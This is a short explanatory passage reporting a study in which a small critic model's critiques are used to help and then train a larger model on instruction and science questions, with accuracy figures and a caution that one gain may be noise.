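The quality of the critique mattered. Jin and colleagues gave the larger model 16 attempts at each science question and measured the share of questions it got right at least once. That share was 83.8% without critiques, 92.4% when they reused a critique that had fixed a wrong answer (where one existed), and 83.3% when they reused one that had made a right answer wrong.

They then trained the larger model on the weak critic's advice. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was right. The model learned to answer as if it had seen the critique. Its average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. For science questions, they used a smaller pair, a 1.7B critic and a 4B model. The 4B model's average accuracy on 121 questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training, so the gain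 may be mostly noise.

This trained the answering model, not the critic, but it suggests that a vague hint can be enough when the stronger model already has the knowledge. The hint still has to point towards the flaw. A critic that only asks for more baselines gives a stronger model no reason to check whether the results support the conclusion.
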